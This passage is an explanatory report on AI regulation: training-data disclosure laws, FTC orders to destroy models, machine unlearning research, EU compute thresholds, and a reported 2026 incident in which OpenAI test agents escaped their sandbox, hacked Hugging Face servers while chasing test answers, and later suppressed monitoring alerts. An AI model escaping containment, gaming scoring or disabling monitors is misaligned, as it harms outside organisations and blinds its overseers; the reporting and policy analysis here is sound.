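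AB 2013 does not require developers to list the sites they crawled, but they must say whether they cleaned the data and why. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that this disclosure could reveal whether a developer filtered out weapons-related data. It calls removing some data probably the best safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. A developer could still answer in one sentence. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators replaced a "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary", and it is unclear whether a bare list of sources would be enough.

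PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad. Comparing disclosures can still reveal differences. OpenAI disclosed in California that it began collecting data around 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The crawled data may include pages that someone else collected, which could explain the earlier date, but the form has a separate field for public datasets compiled by others.

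Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training-data law on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure the next day. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation. It also objected that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow.

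In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) explains that xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret but had not identified anything unusual about its own datasets or cleaning methods. On the free-speech claim, the judge treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose a product, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this point, but to have the law suspended, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

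The trade-secret objection is stronger for some facts than for others. Competitors already know that everyone uses Common Crawl, and website owners can see GPTBot in their logs. But a rival could gain a good deal from learning how a developer mixes its sources or which obscure archive improved its model. In line with this distinction, the Commission's form doesn't require the exact mixture, and it requires little about licensed data because those rightsholders already know about the deal. The AI Act also lets the AI Office demand more detailed technical documentation in confidence, which protects secrets but doesn't help an author deciding whether to sue.

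### Orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that deceive customers or misuse their data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook profiles for political targeting, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Two years later it took the same approach with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had told many users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, and had used their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses.

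| Company and year | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected data from children under 13 on a diet app without parents' permission | The children's data and any models or algorithms developed with it |
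| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Photos of shoppers collected for the system, and any models or algorithms developed with them |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold the browsing records of people who had installed its privacy software | The records passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms derived from them |
| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Sold phone location data without verifying consent | Past location data and products developed from it |

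Rite Aid also had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years and tell other companies that held the photos to delete them.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the Everalbum order made the company give up "the fruits of its deception". A fine alone would not have done that, and the FTC often can't impose one for a first offence. But all five cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide the limits of the agency's power to order models deleted. Enforcement also relies heavily on companies to report truthfully. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and an inspector would find it very hard to prove that no copy survives.

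The order to delete its models did Everalbum little harm. By the time it settled, the company had closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the app's photos. A face recognition model performs a single task and is usually small enough to retrain in days on the remaining data.

Removing even a single book from a general model with certainty means retraining the model, which takes as long as the original training. If the old model is deleted before the new one is ready, customers' products that rely on it stop working until then.

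### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest American settlement over training data, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to delete or change its models. Authors had sued the company for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was lawful. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them, and he ruled that building this permanent collection was not fair use.

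Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 482,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them. It did not have to delete, retrain or change any model. A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

Everalbum's case was different because the company had misled people about the very use that produced its models. Alsup had found the training itself lawful, so the authors had a strong claim to the files and to money but a weak one to Claude.

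Other copyright cases could also lead to orders to destroy models. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked for this to cover both the models and the training sets. For the models, the request depends on whether a model counts as a copy of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two models behaved differently. A court could end up treating only memorised passages as copies.

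### Can a developer remove the data's influence instead?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally well have come from running the same training procedure on the rest of the dataset.

A developer can prepare for this by splitting the data into separate shards, training a small model on each and combining the models' answers, as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one small model. With 20 shards, ten random deletions affect an average of 40% of the shards (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a hundred affect 99%, which removes nearly all the saving. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious loss for a language model.

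Most unlearning methods for language models are approximate. One method reverses the sign of the usual training step for the forbidden text, *w* → *w* + η·∂L/∂*w*, while training normally on other text so that the model stays useful. The model soon stops producing the forbidden text, but it may still contain the information.

Deeb and Roger tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asking about others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge had still been there. Zhang and colleagues found the same year that rounding a model's weights, which is routinely done to save memory, could undo the unlearning. Models that kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding had 83% of it afterward. MUSE, a third test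 from 2024, applied eight unlearning methods to news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most reduced copying, but only one avoided leaving clear signs of which texts the model had been trained on, and the methods often reduced the model's general ability.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested a more durable way to remove a skill from a model. They suppressed the skill, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the suppressed version. The copy learned the permitted behaviour and much less of the hidden skill. In small experiments, it resisted relearning the skill about as well as a model trained from the start on filtered data, but the method took 60 to 80% as much compute as full retraining.

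Approximate unlearning could therefore be a reasonable remedy when the complaint is that a hosted chatbot recites someone's song, because the company keeps the weights and can block the recitation. It is a poor substitute when the weights are public, or when the law is meant to stop a company from profiting from data it took.

### When is deleting a model excessive?

Companies can object that deleting a model punishes them for a small part of their work. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, including 100,000 pirated books of 100,000 tokens each. The books make up 0.1% of the data, but destroying the model would also destroy what it learned from the other 99.9%. Hospitals or schools that rely on the model would lose a service although they did nothing wrong.

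Supporters of deletion reply that a share of tokens is a bad measure of value, since developers seek out books because they are better than most web pages. They also argue that if a company can always keep the model, it can simply budget for the penalty. The $1.5 billion settlement was large, but Anthropic had announced $13 billion in new investment the same week.

A court could avoid much of the waste of deleting a model by letting the developer withdraw it once its successor is ready, and requiring the successor to leave out the unlawful data. Frontier developers replace their models every few months anyway. The successor would need checking too, because developers increasingly train new models on the outputs of old ones. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' face data. If a court applied similar wording to GPT-5.4, it would have to decide whether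 the order also covered GPT-6 Astra, which was trained partly on GPT-5.4's outputs. The regulator could at least find that connection in OpenAI's EU summary, which lists the older model under synthetic data.

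## The EU rule that applies while a model is being trained

The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarise their training data when they release a model, but its rule on "systemic risk" can apply months earlier, before the main training run starts. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer that expects to exceed that threshold must notify the European Commission. Systemic risk means a danger specific to the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

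Lawmakers chose compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily.

### Estimating a training run

For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives

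*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. To predict the next token, the software does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much work, or four more operations per weight.

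Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but less than a fifth of 10²⁶. With the same amount of data, any dense model with more than about 111 billion parameters would exceed the EU's threshold.

A developer can also estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. At 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 26 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting them would cost about $25 million.

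The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It counts every operation equally, whereas the American chip rules give more weight to operations on numbers with more bits.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which are divided into sections and use only a few of them on each token. The guidelines offer the 6*PD* shortcut for dense models. Their more general formula multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, so it leaves out unused sections. DeepSeek-V3's total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts only the weights in use and is a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would give a total six times the threshold.

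### When the two weeks begin

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the second condition, the duty can apply before training starts. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing power before pretraining and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold.

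The example run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its fifteenth day. If the two-week notice period started only then, the notice would be due on day 29, after training had ended on day 27. But a developer that settled its plans two months before the run would have to give notice about six weeks before training began.

The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because the Commission treats a model and all the developer's later work on it as one model. If a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total crosses the threshold, even if the model is already on sale.

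The developer only has to notify the Commission of a training run and does not need its approval to begin. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to models that a company never sells.

### What counts towards the total

The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission then makes several exceptions.

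| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the stronger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
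| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it | No |

Discarded samples can add a lot to the compute total. If a 200-billion-parameter dense model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion for training, generating all 10 trillion takes about 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All of that compute counts, including the 90% spent on discarded text.

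The exception for distillation, by contrast, leaves some compute out of the total. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then use that model to teach a small one. The small model's total would include the compute used to generate its training data, if that data is private, but not the compute used to train the large model. The small model could therefore gain much of the large model's ability and stay below the threshold.

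The research exception refers to lessons learnt "by humans". Developers increasingly use AI agents to run experiments and find better training methods, and it is unclear whether the compute used for this work counts when an agent learns the lesson.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's released model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For the 200-billion-parameter example, a third of the original compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train all its weights on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission expects few modifications to be that large at present.

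This limit is a poor test for dangerous modifications because removing a safeguard takes very little compute. The attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 305 million tokens. On the example model, that would take about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of the limit. The original developer is mainly responsible for anticipating small changes like this, since it has to assess the model's risks throughout the model's life.

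### Contesting the classification

When a developer notifies the European Commission about a model, it can argue that the model is an exception and should not count as posing systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. Its best argument is that the model can't match the most advanced ones, supported by test scores or, before training is finished, by forecasts of those scores. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve, so the developer of a model that only just crosses 10²⁵ FLOP should find this easier to show over time.

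A developer can't avoid the classification by promising safeguards, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks that need managing. The duties continue while officials consider a developer's argument against the classification. A developer whose argument succeeds must notify them again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The Act's criteria include the model's size, test results, number of users and ability to handle different kinds of input. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company.

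Once the classification applies, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them. Open-weight developers have the same duties. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, so developers must start assessing and reducing risk before the model is finished.

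### What the code of practice asks during training

Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer should write a framework for managing systemic risk and finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework defines levels of risk and explains what the developer will do at each one. It also gives the developer's estimate of when a model will reach a level that none of its existing models has reached.

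During development, signatories agree to run quick tests at points they choose in advance, which can depend on time, training compute or the stage of the work. They save the full evaluation for later. They also agree to protect the weights against theft by outsiders and employees, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company sets its own standard for "acceptable", so one developer could keep training where a more cautious one would stop.

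The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, employees can't properly test a partly trained model if the training team has reserved all the chips.

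OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

When the duties began in August 2025, companies already training a model above the threshold had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers started a year later and allow it to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

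According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, the AI Office asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties in its first formal requests that August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* cites Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that officials asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. Only some developers received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others.

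Companies have a legal duty to answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a further demand and then impose a fine. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures govern a model's availability on the market, so they don't give officials a simple way to halt a training run. But they give a developer that hopes to sell in Europe a reason to listen to officials during training.

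In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The enforcement made public so far has consisted mostly of questions, and it provides little evidence of whether the early notices work. Developers submit these notices confidentially, so outsiders can't easily tell how many have done so or how long before training they did.

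### How many models cross the line

Only a handful of models had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Of those available in the EU, only Inflection-2 had been officially reported by its developer as crossing it. By April 2025 about 30 models had crossed the threshold, two of them above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The same paper forecasts 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. If the count grew from 30 to 165 at a constant percentage rate, it would reach about 65 by the end of 2026.

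These counts are rough because many developers don't publish their compute. Epoch AI, the research group behind the April 2025 figures, looks for likely candidates by checking which companies have enough chips and which models have high test scores. The counts also differ from the number of models under the EU's rules, because some models aren't available in Europe, the Commission may exempt others, and it can designate models below the compute threshold.

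### The American reporting duty

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set its main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Developers of models above that threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty to report computing clusters began at 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s running at full speed.

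The example training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore trigger the EU's duties but would have fallen below the main American threshold. The American duty was also narrower, since it required developers to report the results of safety tests but not to reduce the risks they found. It was broader in one respect, because it applied to developing a model whether or not the company planned to sell it.

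*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that both the EU Act and the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on the assumption that ever larger pretraining runs would remain the main source of new capabilities.

### Does training compute still measure capability?

There is good evidence that the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it 21 months later with roughly a sixth of that compute, which is close to the reduction expected from halving every eight months.

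Reinforcement learning can widen this gap. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had taken. In January 2025, R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests, but its total compute was well below half the EU's threshold. The Commission counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a relatively small amount can add a great deal of ability.

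A model's performance also depends on how much computing power is used to run it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of a set of hard problems on any one attempt, and software can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, 20 attempts per problem would solve 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the problems on average. This takes 20 times as much computing power from the user but doesn't change the model's training compute. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that heavy computation during use could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. That hundredfold gap is illustrative, not measured, but the Act's threshold is based on training compute, so it would not capture even a much smaller gap.

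Caputo adds that the law refers to "models", while the danger may come from a whole system, such as a model with web access, memory and tools for writing and running code. Two companies could build different systems on the same weights and face very different risks.

The threshold still has some use despite these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, but they expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold drawn today. The threshold is much less reliable for models just behind the frontier, such as R1. It also covers a growing number of models that were impressive two years ago but no longer are. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed even the higher American threshold of 10²⁶ by 2030, which could be too many for a regulator to watch closely.

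The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law. Raising it would shorten the list but leave out more models like R1, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single threshold can fix both problems, because developers get very different results from the same compute.

### A first screen, or a rule for large companies

Ansari proposes keeping the threshold as a first screen to identify models for closer examination. The Act partly works this way, since a developer can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A developer can make its case before training, but officials will usually need test results or user numbers before they designate a model, and by then it is probably too late to act during training.

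Rules could also apply when people use a model. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit how people run models, and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their rules would cover all the frontier work of any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding in 2024 and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold at that level would have excluded it, but a spending threshold would have covered it along with everything else OpenAI built.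 Company-wide rules could also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or stealing a new training method.

Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It also avoids some problems with counting compute, such as how to treat a training run that fails and restarts. But regulators would need to decide which spending counts as AI research. They would also have to combine the accounts of related companies so that a developer couldn't split itself up to stay under the limit. The accounts of private companies abroad are particularly hard to check.

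The bigger weakness of a spending limit is that a small company could download a strong open-weight model, fine-tune it cheaply and stay far below any sensible limit. The EU's one-third rule usually wouldn't cover that company either.

A law can combine a compute threshold with a trigger based on the developer's size. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU uses a single model's compute to decide who is covered, but its code of practice covers how the whole company staffs and manages risk. Adding a spending trigger to the EU's system would cover large developers whose best models stay under 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission could keep the compute threshold to identify a new company's first large training run.

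## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the law on unreleased models

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of them was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident raised the question of what a developer must do about a capable model it never releases. Few rules answer this clearly, although the EU's compute threshold can bring a model under the law while it is still in training.

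### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had set up the test environment to keep the agents off the internet, but some got out and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

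| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team makes repairs, and testing later resumes |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords online, run code on its servers and spread to more of them |
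| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert leads staff to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its disclosure to say that the unreleased model was an internal prototype, which it had since shut down and encrypted. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the break-in to that model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

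The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face was not the only victim, and by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

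Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, so days of further hacking did not raise their scores. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating.

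The dates show that a developer may know little about its own models. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before the OpenAI alert that led to the discovery. The managers who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

### Missing safeguards and later changes

OpenAI had run the test without the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks, to measure the most the models could do. In a later experiment, it gave a model the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

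The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These covered most of its internal coding agents but not this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors work, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour.

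OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI made these substantial changes voluntarily and can reverse them.

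Sabin reports that in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### How internal deployment differs from release

In January 2026, six months before the break-in, Kwon and Casper argued in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law pays too little attention to models used only by their developers.

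Companies often give their staff models with fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. These include "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Researchers need them to test for dangerous knowledge, which is hidden when a model refuses to answer.

Internal models can also do more than released ones. A customer's chatbot normally can't change the developer's software, but an internal research agent may be able to read and edit the company's private code, start training runs and give instructions to other models. A careless or malicious employee with permission to rewrite the agent's instructions could do a lot of damage.

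Outsiders see very little of this. Hugging Face learned of the July agents only because they attacked it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, nobody outside the company would have noticed.

ExploitGym was a test, so strictly speaking the July break-in did not involve internal deployment. But it shared the reduced safeguards and poor visibility of internal deployment, and similar problems have since appeared in models doing real work. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The difference between testing and use also matters legally, because a duty to assess "internal use" may not cover a model that is only being tested.

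### Unclear scope, one-time checks and missing information

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, and found three gaps that recur across them.

One problem is that the scope of the two state laws is unclear. They define deployment as making a model available to a third party, then add separate duties for a developer that uses a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how far the company relies on its work, so each developer can pick the reading that suits it.

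Another problem is that the laws rely on checks at particular moments, although internal models change all the time. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, but no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under criteria the company wrote itself. A public product changes less often because customers want stable versions.

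Quarterly reports don't solve this problem. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May and first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, 46 days later, so both events could fall between two consecutive reports.

The remaining gap is that officials can't ask for the test results of a model they don't know exists. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But the department would first have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody.

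The table updates Kwon and Casper's comparison to December 2026.

| Law | Status | Coverage of internal use | When the developer must look again | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Probable for most working systems, with an exemption for scientific research | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgement | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed reports only for models on the market |
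| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Explicit, but "extensively" is undefined | Quarterly, with a yearly review of the framework | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
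| Federal risk evaluation bill | Lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it | Duty to cooperate, with no effective penalty before release | Yearly updates of the plan sent to Congress | Code, data and weights on request |

Kwon and Casper studied the texts of these laws, not how officials apply them, so some of the problems they worry about could be smaller in practice. The Hugging Face incident supports their concern about missing information, because OpenAI's regulators learned of the incident from public announcements.

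### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 has applied to OpenAI since January 2026. Yet the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt in July, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

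The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which is the category closest to what happened. But the behaviour must materially increase catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it occurs in a test designed to produce it. ExploitGym was designed to make models attack software, though not OpenAI's own defences, so lawyers could dispute whether that exception applies. The exception would be harder to apply to the October finding about agents that switched off monitoring in ordinary internal use.

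Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Pho reports that Wiener now thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law.

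SB 53 does impose other duties that affect unreleased models. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or propose another reasonable schedule. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how they manage them.

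Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released its Astra models. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. If the accusation is right, a private group could spot the lapse because the missing documents were supposed to be public. It could not have checked the confidential summaries of internal use this way.

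ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, is more sympathetic to the law's approach, which trusts developers to manage risk and gives officials some means of checking their claims. It still concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

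In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law the company had opposed before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

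The register is the law's main improvement on California's. Developers with a link to New York must identify themselves to the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and must renew the filing every two years. Officials can learn from the register whom to ask, but not which internal models a company has or what those models can do.

New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. If New York's definition follows California's as closely as the rest of its law does, a developer would not have to report a repeat of the July break-in there either.

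New York's law also omits the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. California forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These employees may be the only independent source of information about a model that nobody outside the company can see.

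### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model that stays in-house?

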